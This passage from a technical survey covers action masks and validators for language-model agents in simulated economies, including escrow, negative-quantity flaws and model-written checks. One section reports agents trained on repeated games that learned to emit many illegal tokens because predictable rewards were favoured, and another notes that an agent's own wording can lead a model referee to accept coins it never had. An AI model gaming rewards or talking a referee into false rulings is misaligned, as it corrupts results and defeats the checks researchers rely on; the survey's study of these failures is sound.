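Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 puzzles and in full games against Stockfish at its lowest skill level. At both sizes, models trained with VAM solved more puzzles and made better moves than models given the same training without the shrinking list. The 3-billion model trained with VAM also solved more puzzles than the 7-billion model trained without it. Zhang and colleagues show the size of these gains only in charts. The comparison prompt also listed every legal move, so listing the moves cannot by itself explain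 the gains, though the two prompts differ somewhat in wording.

A simulation engine can list every feasible action in a small economy, just as a chess program can list every legal move. Rating those actions is harder, because a simulated shop usually has no equivalent of Stockfish, the chess engine that evaluates moves. Zhang and colleagues warn that very large action spaces would need a way to generate candidate actions, because the full list would be too long.

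### Penalties for illegal tokens

Researchers can also penalize a language model for illegal actions during training instead of masking them. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with Gemma-2-2b, a small model, in repeated two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each action is a single token, such as "C" to cooperate or "D" to defect, and any other token is illegal. They decided against masking illegal tokens because that can change the model's scores in unexpected ways, and against resampling until an answer was legal because that takes more computing time.

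The penalty for an illegal token is always one unit below the lowest payoff in the game, so it is worse than any legal outcome of that round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lowest payoff is 0, so the penalty is −1. In the game of chicken, each player gets −5 for a crash, so the penalty is −6. If only one player's token is illegal, the other player learns nothing from the round.

Even so, some agents learned to produce many illegal tokens under the default training settings. Garcia Segura and colleagues trace some of these cases to the part of the network that predicts future rewards. The training method partly favors accurate predictions, and an agent that always answers illegally has very predictable rewards. They solved the problem by slowing training and giving the predictions less weight. In later tests with reworded prompts, 0–4% of rounds contained an illegal token.

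These tokens are malformed output, since both actions in the games are always feasible. A penalty for overspending would be harder to learn from, because the same bid is legal on one turn and illegal on the next.

### Why budgets are hard to mask

A bid for one item is easy to mask because the price is either within the balance or not, but an order for several goods is harder. Suppose an agent has 9 tokens, good A costs 4 and good B costs 3. The table shows what each bundle costs.

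| | No B | 1 B | 2 B | 3 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No A | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 A | 4 | 7 | 10 (too much) | 13 (too much) |
| 2 A | 8 | 11 (too much) | 14 (too much) | 17 (too much) |

Suppose an agent has 9 tokens to spend on good A, which costs 4 tokens per unit, and good B, which costs 3. It can afford seven bundles, including the empty one. A mask that limits each good separately would allow up to two units of A and up to three of B. Each limit is correct on its own, but together they allow 12 bundles, including one that costs 17 tokens. If the engine instead reserved 4.5 tokens for each good, the agent could never overspend, but it could choose only four of the seven bundles it can afford.

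Limiting each part of an action separately keeps the number of scores small. An action in μRTS has eight parts, including the unit, the type of action and the direction. On the largest map, scoring every combination would require about 3 billion scores, while scoring each part separately requires 1,188. Huang and Ontañón masked only two of the parts, so their agents could still combine a valid unit with unsuitable settings for the rest.

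Software can also limit action masking. The masked training algorithm in Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, a reinforcement learning library, accepts discrete actions but not continuous amounts, so a designer who uses it has to divide money into steps.

Listing each affordable bundle as a separate entry makes the mask exact, but the list grows quickly with the number of goods. With two goods, the list in the example has seven entries. With ten goods at 1 token each, 9 tokens can buy 92,378 different bundles, counting the empty one. The vending-machine simulation of Shi and colleagues has 1,372 products, which gives 941,878 ways to order just two units.

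**Choosing goods one by one.** The agent can instead choose a quantity for one good at a time, while the engine updates the limit after each choice:

q_i ≤ ⌊(B − Σ_{j<i} p_j q_j) / p_i⌋

Here B is the available balance, p_i and q_i are the price and quantity of good i, the sum is the cost of the goods already chosen, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, the agent can first take 0, 1 or 2 units of good A. If it takes 1, it has 5 tokens left, and the limit for good B falls from 3 to 1. This procedure can produce all seven affordable bundles and no others, without the engine having to list them.

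The order of the goods affects the result. An agent that picks at random from the allowed quantities spends an average of 4 tokens on A and 2 on B if A comes first. If B comes first, it spends 1.5 on A and 4.5 on B.

Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks*, studied this bias in agents that divide a whole budget into shares. Their method handles several constraints at once, such as a cap of 30% on one industry. Before choosing each share, the agent solves two small optimisation problems to find the lowest and highest values that leave a feasible choice for the remaining shares. They prove that the agent never breaks a constraint and can reach every feasible allocation. But if it divides a budget among seven items by choosing uniformly at random within these limits, the first item receives half the budget on average, the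 second a quarter, and the last two less than 2% each.

To correct this, Winkel and colleagues sample many allocations evenly from the feasible set and adjust the agent's starting probabilities to match them. Agents trained without this correction learned more slowly and settled on worse allocations. Reversing the order made no significant difference when the correction was used. In tests on investment portfolios, computer workloads and an artificial task, the method earned higher rewards than the alternatives and broke no constraints, whereas methods that only penalised violations continued to produce them. Solving all the optimisation problems takes considerable computing time, but a single budget constraint needs only the subtraction and division above.

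A language model doesn't start from random choices, so the correction does not apply directly. The order in which the agent chooses goods could still matter. An agent trying to buy one unit of A and two of B may buy the A and then be able to afford only one B, although it would have preferred three units of B to that bundle. An engine could randomize the order of the goods, or ask the agent to plan the whole purchase first.

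Choosing step by step also works for rules that involve several agents, as long as the mask accounts for the consequences of each choice. In *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a program hands out goods one at a time and must keep the division fair after every step. The division counts as fair if no agent would prefer another's goods after the most valuable one is removed. Suppose one of two agents has a good worth 5, the other has nothing, and the next good is worth 3. If the first agent got both, it would still have 3 after losing the better one, and the other agent would prefer that to nothing. The mask therefore forces the program to give the second good to the other agent.

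A look-ahead mask can reach a point where it blocks every action. Yang and colleagues show that this cannot happen when all agents assign the same values to the goods, but it can when their values differ and the goods arrive one by one. A mask that enforces a budget avoids this problem if the agent may always buy nothing. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the look-ahead mask guaranteed fairness, but the trained program did little better with it than a simple rule that gives each good to the agent with the least. When the goods arrived one by one, the program scored 0.9701 out of 1 and the rule scored 0.9694.

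### How masks fail

**Outdated masks.** A mask describes the state when the engine computed it, and that state may change while a model is writing its answer. Agents that choose at the same time can also conflict, even if every mask was correct. In Ali and colleagues' factory, each workstation has its own agent, and two of them may claim the same task. When that happens, the program goes through the agents in random order, applies each choice to a copy of the factory and computes a new mask for the next agent. With language models, this would require extra calls to ask some agents again. Otherwise, the engine has to check each action when carrying it out.

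A mask that is too strict hides legal actions, and the error doesn't appear in the engine's log. For example, a mask that subtracts escrowed tokens twice can remove every bid, and the log then contains no attempted or rejected bids. A mask can also enforce a rule that seems obvious but is wrong. In Cattle Trade, a player with no money is allowed to challenge as a bluff. Masks predicted by a trained network can introduce errors too. One of Zabounidis and colleagues' agents scored 45.0 in Craftax with exact masks and 21.2 with predicted ones.

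Even a correct mask can hide useful information. If Upgrade is missing from the menu, a language model may not collect the materials an upgrade requires. The engine can avoid this by listing Upgrade as unavailable and naming what the agent lacks.

A list of 92,378 bundles is too long for a prompt. A shortlist would fit, but it would leave out legal actions. The engine can instead have the agent choose the type of action, then the good, then the quantity, from a short menu at each step. This takes more calls, and the state has more time to change before the agent finishes choosing.

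Training with a mask does not change the scores of infeasible actions, so the agent never learns to avoid them. In μRTS, removing the mask after training cut the reward from 40 to about 17 on the two largest maps, where agents then named an invalid unit at least 150 times in a game of up to 200 steps. In Craftax, the reward of the best agent trained with only a mask fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when the mask was removed. An agent trained this way still needs the mask after training.

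A language model that is only prompted has nothing to unlearn. If the program has access to the model's probabilities, it can also record the share of probability that the mask removes, to measure the attempts it prevents. In the example at the start of this section, that share is 66%, even though the agent never attempts an infeasible action.

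## Rule-based validators and the ledger behind them

A mask can be out of date, and a model can choose an action that isn't on its menu, so the engine needs to check the agent's choice again before updating the ledger. The verifier in Xu and colleagues' game economy is one example of such a check. The simplest validator is ordinary code that compares numbers.

### From order to payment

The pseudocode below handles a purchase from another agent. The buyer's money is in two accounts, one available and one reserved for open orders.

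```
submit(buyer, text):
    order = parse(text)              # malformed output stops here
    look up the preconditions of order.action
    reject unless every precondition holds in the current state
    reject unless quantity is a whole number ≥ 1 and price ≥ 0
    cost = price × quantity + fees
    as one indivisible step:
        reject unless cost ≤ available[buyer]
        available[buyer] −= cost
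        reserved[buyer]  += cost

settle(order):
    as one indivisible step:
        reserved[buyer]     −= cost
        available[seller]   += price × quantity
        available[operator] += fees
        move the goods from seller to buyer
        undo everything if any balance or stock is negative,
            or if the total of money or goods has changed
```

A step is indivisible if the engine completes either all of it or none of it, and no other order can read or change the ledger while it runs. Without that protection, a crash after the engine debits the buyer but before it credits the seller would erase the money from the ledger.

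If a buyer with 100 tokens orders 4 units at 20 tokens each in a market that charges 1 token per order, the full cost is 81 tokens.

| | Before | After reservation | After settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, available | 100 | 19 | 19 |
| Buyer, reserved | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| Seller | 50 | 50 | 130 |
| Market operator | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The validator must include the fee when it compares an order's cost with the buyer's balance. Five units at 20 tokens each cost 100 tokens, but the 1-token fee raises the total to 101, which is more than this buyer has.

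The last two lines of the pseudocode test the result instead of the order. They can reveal a mistake that the earlier tests missed, including a bug in the engine itself. Some actions legitimately create or destroy money, such as Recharge in Xu and colleagues' game. The general conservation test is therefore

M_after = M_before + M_created − M_destroyed

where M is the total money in the economy and the last two terms include only the amounts that the rules allow. An engine that runs this test after every transfer can identify the faulty action at once. If it runs the test once a round, it learns only that something went wrong. Balances should be whole numbers of the smallest unit, because ordinary decimal arithmetic on a computer leaves tiny rounding errors (0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3) that would set off false alarms.

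A transfer can leave the total number of tokens unchanged and still be wrong. If the engine pays 80 tokens to the wrong seller, the total is still 150 and no balance is negative.

Some simulation software has these protections built in. abcEconomics, a Python platform for economic simulations, handles all exchange, production and consumption itself, so when agent A gives a good to agent B, A no longer has it. Agents do not edit their own stocks. According to the platform's documentation, an attempt to produce, offer, sell or buy with too few goods raises a *NotEnoughGoods* exception that identifies the agent, the good and the missing amount. The programmer specifies what the agent should do instead.

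### Negative quantities

A simpler validator might test only whether the cost is at most the agent's cash. An order for −5 units at 20 costs −100, which is less than any balance, so it passes. The engine then subtracts −100 from the agent's cash, and the agent gains 100.

Online shops can have this flaw too. *CWE-1284*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers quantities that a program fails to validate. In its example code, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, the price is fixed at 20.00 and the customer chooses the quantity, so a negative quantity credits the customer's account instead of charging it. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists a real shop program with the same weakness and rates the flaw critical. The program's developers added a check that changes any negative quantity to 1. That protects the shop's money, but in a simulation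 it would record a purchase the agent never requested, so rejecting the order is safer.

An agent can enter a negative purchase quantity without trying to cheat. Some trading records write a sale as a negative purchase, and a model may copy that convention.

The tests after settlement catch only some of these orders. If the engine changes only the buyer's account, as in the shop example, the total rises by 100 tokens and the conservation test fails. If it also takes the 100 tokens from the seller's account, the total stays the same. The buyer's stock falls by 5 units, but the test for negative stocks fails only if the buyer had fewer than 5. A buyer with 8 units would end up with 3, having forced the seller to buy 5 at the list price.

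A validator should test quantity and price separately before multiplying them. Testing only the cost would let through an order for −5 units at −20, because the minus signs cancel to give a cost of 100. The tests should also specify what is allowed ("reject unless price ≥ 0") rather than what is forbidden ("reject if price < 0"). Python's standard JSON reader accepts the value NaN ("not a number"), and every size comparison with NaN is false, so only the first form rejects a NaN price.

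### Several orders against one balance

An agent with 100 tokens places two orders for 70 tokens each. If the engine checks each order against the full balance of 100, it accepts both, and the agent owes 140. The test for negative balances would stop the second payment at settlement, but by then the seller may have turned down other buyers.

Reserving tokens closes this gap, as escrow does in *The AI Economist*. When the engine accepts the first order, it moves 70 tokens out of the available balance, so the second order fails because only 30 remain available.

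The comparison and the reservation must happen in one indivisible step. Otherwise, in simulations where agents act in parallel, two orders that arrive together can both be checked against a balance of 100 before either one reduces it. Concordia, a simulation library from Google DeepMind, has a mode in which all agents submit their buy and sell orders at once. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, Concordia's developers fixed the inventory component in September 2024 so that parallel processes could use it safely.

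Reserving the full cost of every order can also be too strict. An agent may want only one of two items, each priced at 70, and order both to buy from whichever seller accepts first. If the engine guarantees that one purchase cancels the other order, it needs to reserve only 70 for the pair. Without that guarantee, it has to reserve 140, and an agent with less than that cannot place both orders.

### Delays before settlement

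In many simulated economies, an agent orders on one day and pays on another. Suppose an agent with 100 tokens orders goods for 80, to be paid on delivery in three days. The order passes the check because the agent has enough tokens at the time. The next day the agent pays 60 in rent, so when the goods arrive it has only 40 left and can't pay for them.

The engine can reserve the 80 tokens when it accepts the order. This secures the payment but leaves the agent only 20 tokens for a rent of 60, so the designer has to decide whether the order or the rent takes priority. Alternatively, the engine can repeat the check on delivery and cancel the order if the agent no longer has enough tokens. This lets the agent spend the tokens before delivery but puts the risk on the seller, who may have held the goods for three days.

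An engine cannot always reserve everything an order depends on. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a city economy in monthly steps. Households and firms decide at the end of each month, using information from earlier steps, and the purchases follow in the next month. A firm can therefore raise its price in the same round that a household plans to buy at the old one. SimCity reduces the problem by having households set the share of income they spend on each good, so when a price rises, they buy less instead of spending more.

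For orders with a fixed quantity, the agent can state the price or stock level it expects, and the engine carries out the order only if that value is still current. Programmers call this *compare and swap*. Shopify's *Concurrency protection features for inventory and refund mutations* (2025) introduces it for stock updates in online shops, where two programs may try to change the same figure. It would also have helped the agent in *NFTBench* that paid for an item after the seller had used up its last charge. If the order had required one remaining charge, it would have failed and the agent would have paid nothing.

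How an order identifies its target matters for the same reason. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared code edits that named line numbers with edits that quoted the text to be replaced. When the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the exact text never changed the wrong place, and they failed visibly when they found no match, so an agent could try again. An order for "the third offer on the list" carries the same risk as a line number, because the list shifts if another agent buys the first offer. Giving the offer's identifier and price avoids this risk.

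### A language model as referee

Coded validators can only handle actions that a programmer has foreseen. Concordia instead lets agents describe in plain English what they want to do, and a language model decides what happens. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues call this model the game master, after the storyteller in tabletop role-playing games.

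The game master keeps a written memory of events and a set of *grounded variables*, the quantities that matter to the experiment, such as money, possessions or votes. When an agent writes that it buys three loaves from Bob, the game master works out the state of the world, what happens as a result, what each agent sees, and how the grounded variables change. If the attempt conflicts with those variables, the game master tells the agent that the action was invalid. In an economic simulation, it would track each agent's money and "perhaps prevent them from paying more than they have available".

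The outcome is a sentence that the model generates:

e_t ~ p(· | f(z_t), a_t)

Here a_t is the attempted action, z_t is the state of the game master's components, f is a function that turns this state into a prompt, and p is the language model. The symbol ~ means that the event e_t is drawn at random from the model's possible answers, so the same purchase in the same state can succeed in one run and fail in another, unless code determines the outcome.

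Such a referee can judge things that a coded validator cannot.

| Question | Coded validator | Language model as referee |
|---|---|---|
| Can the buyer pay 81 tokens? | Exact comparison | Reads the figures in its prompt and may misjudge them |
| Does the same order always get the same ruling? | Yes, if the state is the same | Not necessarily |
| Can an agent wash dishes in exchange for a meal? | Only if a programmer wrote that action | Can interpret the offer and describe the result |
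| Does a finished report fulfil a contract? | Can check length or deadline | Can judge the content, with some error |
| Is money conserved? | Yes, if the ledger code is correct | Only if code updates the ledger |

A referee that reads balances from text can make the same mistakes as the agents it supervises. The model reviewer in the planning study by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues helped little, but it could not look up the state, so a game master whose prompt includes the current balances should do better.

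The agent's own words can also cause errors, because the action is part of the referee's prompt. If an agent writes "Alice pays with the 50 coins she found yesterday", the referee may accept that she has the coins. The description of an event can disagree with the ledger because the game master decides what happened before working out the effect on money and goods. If the event is described as Alice buying three loaves but the money component calculates that she can afford only two, the agents will remember a sale that the ledger does not contain.

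Concordia's release notes list several repairs to this part of the library. In 2024 its developers rewrote the prompt that calculates inventories and changed the game master's prompt to make the game master equivocate less often. They also added an option, off by default, that stops the inventory component from ever increasing an agent's goods. Taken literally, that option would also keep a buyer from receiving what it paid for, so it suits simulations in which agents only use things up. A bug in ordinary code also used to crash the inventory component when the text of an action contained a colon followed by a space. The notes do not state how often any of these errors occurred.

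A design can also combine the two kinds of referee. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of Concordia, in which each component of the game master can mix Python code with calls to a language model. A designer can leave an outcome entirely to the model, confine it with fixed rules, or choose something in between. A component for buyers and sellers followed in August 2025. If an agent described a purchase in plain English, the model could translate it into a typed order, and code could then check and settle the order. The model might still misread the sentence, for example by recording 30 loaves instead of 3, but the code would stop Alice from spending money she does not have.

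Researchers also restrict the game master by structuring the experiment. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses Concordia to simulate psychology experiments and divides each one into scenes with a set location, cast and list of events. The agents still describe their actions freely, but the game master has fewer outcomes to invent.

*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) rebuilds a version of *The AI Economist* in Concordia, with a single new component that handles the agents' inventory, skill, building, votes and taxes. The game master also acts as the government, and Dizaji varies whether it favours equality or productivity. Agents seemed to build the most houses under a fully collectivist system when the government favoured equality, and under a fully libertarian one when it favoured productivity. Dizaji calls the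 work exploratory and says the findings need further evaluation. Because the game master has both roles, a model that is supposed to favour productivity may also be more likely to rule that an agent has enough wood for a house, and the count of houses would then partly reflect lenient rulings. Using code to check whether the agent has enough wood would prevent this.

### Plausibility limits

Some decisions break no rule but still make no sense. SimCity simulates up to 1,000 households, firms that produce 44 kinds of goods, a government and a central bank over 180 months, with GPT-4o-mini making most of the decisions. Feng and colleagues report that the model occasionally makes extreme decisions, such as changing a price by several orders of magnitude. They use "simple heuristic-based checks" to stop such decisions, but they don't publish the thresholds or how often the checks stopped one.

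A check of this kind is a *plausibility limit*, which reflects what the designer expects agents to do rather than what the economy's rules allow. In one sample prompt from the SimCity paper, a school charges 1,035 for a unit of education. Only a plausibility limit would stop it from raising the price to 1,035,000, since the rules let a firm ask any price and let its customers refuse to pay.

In another prompt, the government has a balance of 878.74 and no savings. The sample answer invests 500,000, about 569 times that balance, without borrowing first. The city's monthly output is almost 2 million, so a plausibility limit might allow this amount, but a comparison with the balance would reject it. SimCity verifies actions before it executes them, but the paper does not show what happened to this one. The answer may come from a different month than the prompt, because the sample answer for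 a firm refers to an efficiency of 64% while the prompt beside it gives 42%.

Choosing the threshold takes judgement. All prices in SimCity start at 50, and in one sample prompt food and drink cost 3,093, about 62 times as much. A limit of ten times the starting price would have blocked that increase, but a limit of ten times the previous month's price probably would not have, because the increase could have been spread over many months.

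A tight limit can also produce the result a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues halved the prices of seven goods and watched them return gradually to their old levels, which they interpret as price stickiness, the tendency of real prices to adjust slowly. To return to their old levels, the prices had to double. If a check allowed increases of at most 20% a month, doubling would take at least four months (1.2³ = 1.73 and 1.2⁴ = 2.07), even if the firms wanted to move faster. A check that allowed tenfold increases would not slow them. The checks in SimCity target changes of several orders of magnitude, so they probably did not cause the stickiness, but readers cannot confirm this without the thresholds.

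Unlike a budget constraint, whose limit follows from the ledger, plausibility limits have to be tuned. A researcher who uses them should therefore publish them, count how often they take effect, and repeat some runs with looser ones.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A validator can accept an action that the rules forbid, which is a *false acceptance*, or refuse one that they allow, which is a *false rejection*. The two rates have different denominators:

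false acceptance rate = infeasible actions accepted / all infeasible actions

false rejection rate = feasible actions rejected / all feasible actions

Accepting the order for −5 units is a false acceptance. Subtracting escrowed tokens from a balance that already excludes them causes false rejections. A validator that rejects every action has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless, so a study has to report both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate.

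Althoubi measured both rates for a program that checks shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, before they run. The test set has 1,986 valid commands from a human-written collection and 7,944 invalid ones that Althoubi made by altering commands in four ways. The program checks whether the command is well formed, whether the tool it names is installed, and whether that tool has the options the command uses. It gets each tool's options from its help text.

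| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Tool exists, command well formed | 50.0% | 0% |
| Both, plus long options only | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Both, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Both, plus all options except ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% |

With all checks on, the false acceptance rate is 4.2%, or about 334 commands, and the false rejection rate is 10.0%, or 198 commands. All of these errors come from the handling of options. The program rejected the 198 valid commands because it had failed to find a real option in the help text. When it found no options at all for a tool, it let the command through.

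In the last row of the table, the program returns no verdict on one ambiguous kind of option, which reduces false rejections. The test could not show whether this also makes the program miss invalid commands, because none of the invalid commands contained an option of that kind. The invalid commands were also artificial, and the 42 commands Althoubi tried from a Claude model were all valid, so the study does not show how many real mistakes the program would catch.

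These error rates do not carry over to a simulated economy. Help text describes a tool incompletely, while the ledger defines what an agent owns. Because the ledger has no missing entries, a budget check that compares an action's cost with the agent's available balance can have zero for both error rates. Any errors come from mistakes in the code or rules the designer left out. The budget check resembles the tests for well-formed commands and installed tools, which never rejected a valid command. Plausibility limits and language-model referees are closer to the check on options, because they compare the action with an imperfect standard of what is acceptable.

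False rejections also matter more when most actions are feasible. In Althoubi's test set, 80% of the commands are invalid, and 97.5% of the program's rejections are correct. Suppose a validator with the same two error rates checks 1,000 actions in a simulated economy, 10 of them infeasible. It would reject 9 or 10 of the infeasible actions and 99 of the 990 feasible ones, so about 91% of its rejections would be wrong.

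Althoubi's remedy is to let only exact checks block a command. A suspicious option produces a warning, but the command still runs. A simulated economy could similarly block orders that violate the budget constraint, but let unusual prices through and log them for the researcher to inspect.

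## Masks and validators learned or written by a model

Hand-written masks and validators work for only one set of rules, so a programmer has to write new ones for every game or economy. Training the language model to follow the rules instead is slow and expensive, and it can make the model worse at other tasks. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had a language model write the checks. As motivation, they cite a chess competition in which illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively small model.

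### How AutoHarness writes a check

A *harness* is the code that connects a language model to its task. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes two Python functions. `propose_action` takes the board as text and returns a move, and `is_legal_action` takes the board and a move and returns whether the move is legal. The model is given a description of the game and its actions, so it does not have to work out the rules from play alone.

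The code then plays ten copies of the game in parallel, for at most 1,000 steps. Play stops when the code crashes or makes an illegal move. The model receives up to five failed steps with their error messages and revises the code. Which function it revises depends on two rulings:

| `is_legal_action` returned | The game ruled the move | The model revises |
|---|---|---|
| True | Illegal | Both functions |
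| False | Illegal | Only `propose_action` |
| True | Legal | Nothing |
| False | Legal | Nothing |

The last row is a false rejection, and the procedure as described never corrects this kind of error. In principle, `is_legal_action` could reject every move and still pass, as long as `propose_action` kept proposing legal moves.

A revision can make the code worse, so AutoHarness keeps earlier versions in a tree and chooses which to revise next by *Thompson sampling*. This method assigns each option a probability distribution for how promising it is, draws a random number from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. Suppose the distribution for a version with a share h of legal moves and n earlier revisions has the mean (1 + h)/(3 + n). The mean is 0.63 for a new version with 90% legal moves and 0.50 for one with 50%, so the search usually revises the first but sometimes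 the second. After six unsuccessful revisions, the mean of the first falls to 0.21, and the search mostly revises the second. The search ends when all moves are legal or time runs out.

The finished code has three possible uses. As a *filter*, it generates a set of legal moves for the language model to rank, much like the menu an action mask produces. As a *verifier*, it checks the move the model has chosen, and if the move fails the check, the model gets a warning and tries again. As a complete *policy*, it chooses every move without a language model. Lou and colleagues mainly tested the verifier, but they also tested the policy in one-player games.

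### Results with generated code

The tests used 145 one- and two-player games from TextArena, a collection of text games. Many of these games are variants of each other, including 13 versions of the dice game Pig. Lou and colleagues removed any list of available moves from the game text. In new test runs of 1,000 steps, with ten random seeds per game, every move in all 145 games was legal. In the 32 games chosen for further tests, training took 14.5 search iterations on average, from 1 in the simplest to 64 in chess.

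In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, rewards ranged from 0 to 1. The last column averages the published rates for each game.

| Agent | Average reward | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Code-only policy | 0.870 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.844 | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with verifier | 0.745 | 99.4% |
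| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 | 93.9% |

The code-only policy leads mainly because of two puzzles. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored higher than the policy in five games, lower in three and the same in eight. GPT-5.2 also made no illegal moves in 14 of the 16 games, so a verifier would be of little help to a model of that strength in most of them.

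The tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640, while the policies Gemini generated as code cost almost nothing to run once written. A simulation could run thousands of agents that use such code, but it would not show a researcher how language models behave in a market, because the code would choose the agents' actions.

In real play, the verifier let some illegal moves through in 7 of the 16 one-player games, and in a sliding-tile puzzle they made up 3.4% of moves. A likely reason is that the earlier test runs consisted of moves from `propose_action`, while in real play the verifier checks moves from the language model, including mistakes that the code would never make.

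### Learning to read the state

AutoHarness has to produce the rules as code, whereas *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) starts from rules written by a person and trains the agent to recognise the state they apply to. In one task, the agent sees a Sudoku grid only as an image. The agent is given a precondition for each action (for example, a 1 can go in a cell only if its row and column contain no other 1) and constraints on the state (for example, a cell cannot contain both a 1 and a 2).

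A neural network reads the image and assigns a probability to each possible description of the grid. Any description that breaks a constraint gets a probability of zero. The program takes the most likely description and masks every action whose precondition is false in it.

Nobody tells the network what the image shows. After each move, it learns only whether the move broke a rule. It estimates the chance that an action a is feasible in state s as

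P(a feasible | s) = Σ P(m | s), summed over the descriptions m in which a's precondition holds

Training raises this estimate after a valid move and lowers it after an invalid one. Because the preconditions link many actions to the same description, the method can learn about several actions from one mistake. In a demonstration with a single invalid move, the method made four infeasible actions less likely, while a penalty-based method made only the attempted one less likely.

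Han and colleagues compared their method with six others on 16 tasks, in five runs each. For four of these tasks, the table gives the share of training episodes with at least one infeasible action.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | Earlier learned mask (PLPG) | Neuro-symbolic mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Placing ten chess queens | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
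| Colouring a graph | 100% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
| Sudoku from images, 5 × 5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

The rate for the neuro-symbolic mask ranged from 0.1% to 6.1% across all 16 tasks and was highest early in training, before the network could read the state. When Han and colleagues replaced the part that enforces the constraints with an ordinary neural network, results became highly unstable.

The image Sudoku already needs 125 true-or-false statements, and the structure that stores the constraints can grow exponentially with the number of statements. A single balance between 0 and 100 tokens would need 101 such statements ("the balance is 37"). The method suits an agent that sees only a screen, since an agent connected to the engine would receive balances as numbers. It still needs correct rules, and Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect rules to future work.

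### What "100% legal" shows

A perfect score on sampled play is not a proof for all states. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, gives a bound on the errors that can remain. If a finished program passes N new, independent runs, then with confidence 1 − δ its chance of failing another run of the same kind is at most

ln(1/δ) / N

Ten AutoHarness runs without an illegal move in a game give a 95% upper bound of 30% on the share of runs in that game that would contain one. Success in 145 games is good evidence that the method usually works, but it does not lower the bound for any particular game.

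The bound also applies only to play that resembles the test. If a rule matters in a share r of test games, the probability that N games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with a small chess-like game in which the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. GPT-5.4-mini wrote code for the game from about 40 random games and a description that omitted the rule. In 9 of 20 attempts, the code matched every sampled game. A planning program that relied on this code won 34.5% of its games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with about 50% expected in an even match.

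In 120 further attempts with more starting games (40 to 200), neither of two GPT-5.4 models wrote the missing rule, although the larger samples almost always contained examples of it. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed, so the models could translate it into code even though they did not infer it from play.

That rule determines the winner, but a rule about which actions are legal can affect just as few runs. Suppose an economy bars firms in default from buying on credit, and this affects one random run in 500. There would be a 92% chance of not seeing the rule applied in 40 runs, and it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

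*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error rate can depend heavily on the opponent. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote complete games as code, which the agent used to plan moves. In gin rummy, the agent forfeited 94% of its games against a strong opponent by crashing or attempting an illegal move, but only 4–13% against one that played at random. Failures were to be expected because the code had already failed many of its training tests, but testing only against random players would have greatly understated them.

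Adding competent play to the test can expose such errors with little extra work. In another game, Aguilar Martín tested a function that infers hidden information. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, yet an agent using it lost every match. Replacing one random game with one played by a competent program revealed four errors. A validator for an economy should likewise be tested on orders from the agents that will use it, in states those agents reach.

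### Budgets, changing prices and simultaneous orders

The budget constraint is hard to learn safely from examples because it compares two numbers that keep changing. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) examines programs that learn only from successful actions and must never allow an infeasible one. It shows that no such program can be guaranteed to learn a rule of the form x ≤ y, such as "cost ≤ balance", to a chosen accuracy.

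Their own algorithm stays safe by allowing an action only in states that lie between the ones it has observed. Suppose it has observed three purchases: at a price of 2 with 10 tokens, at 8 with 10 tokens, and at 2 with 4 tokens. Plotted as points, these form a triangle. The algorithm allows a purchase at 5 with 8 tokens, which falls inside the triangle. It rejects purchases at 9 with 10 tokens and at 2 with 50 tokens, which fall outside it, even though the buyer could afford both. If prices and incomes rise, the algorithm will reject more and more affordable orders until it observes new examples. It could instead abstain in unfamiliar states and let the engine decide, much as Althoubi's command checker gives no verdict on ambiguous options.

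AutoHarness also uses failed actions, and a language model can guess from general knowledge that buyers need enough money. Mordoch and colleagues' result therefore does not apply to AutoHarness, but their guarantee does not cover such guesses either.

A generated check such as `is_legal_action` tests one move on one board and cannot reserve goods or money, so the engine still has to reserve them when agents submit orders simultaneously.

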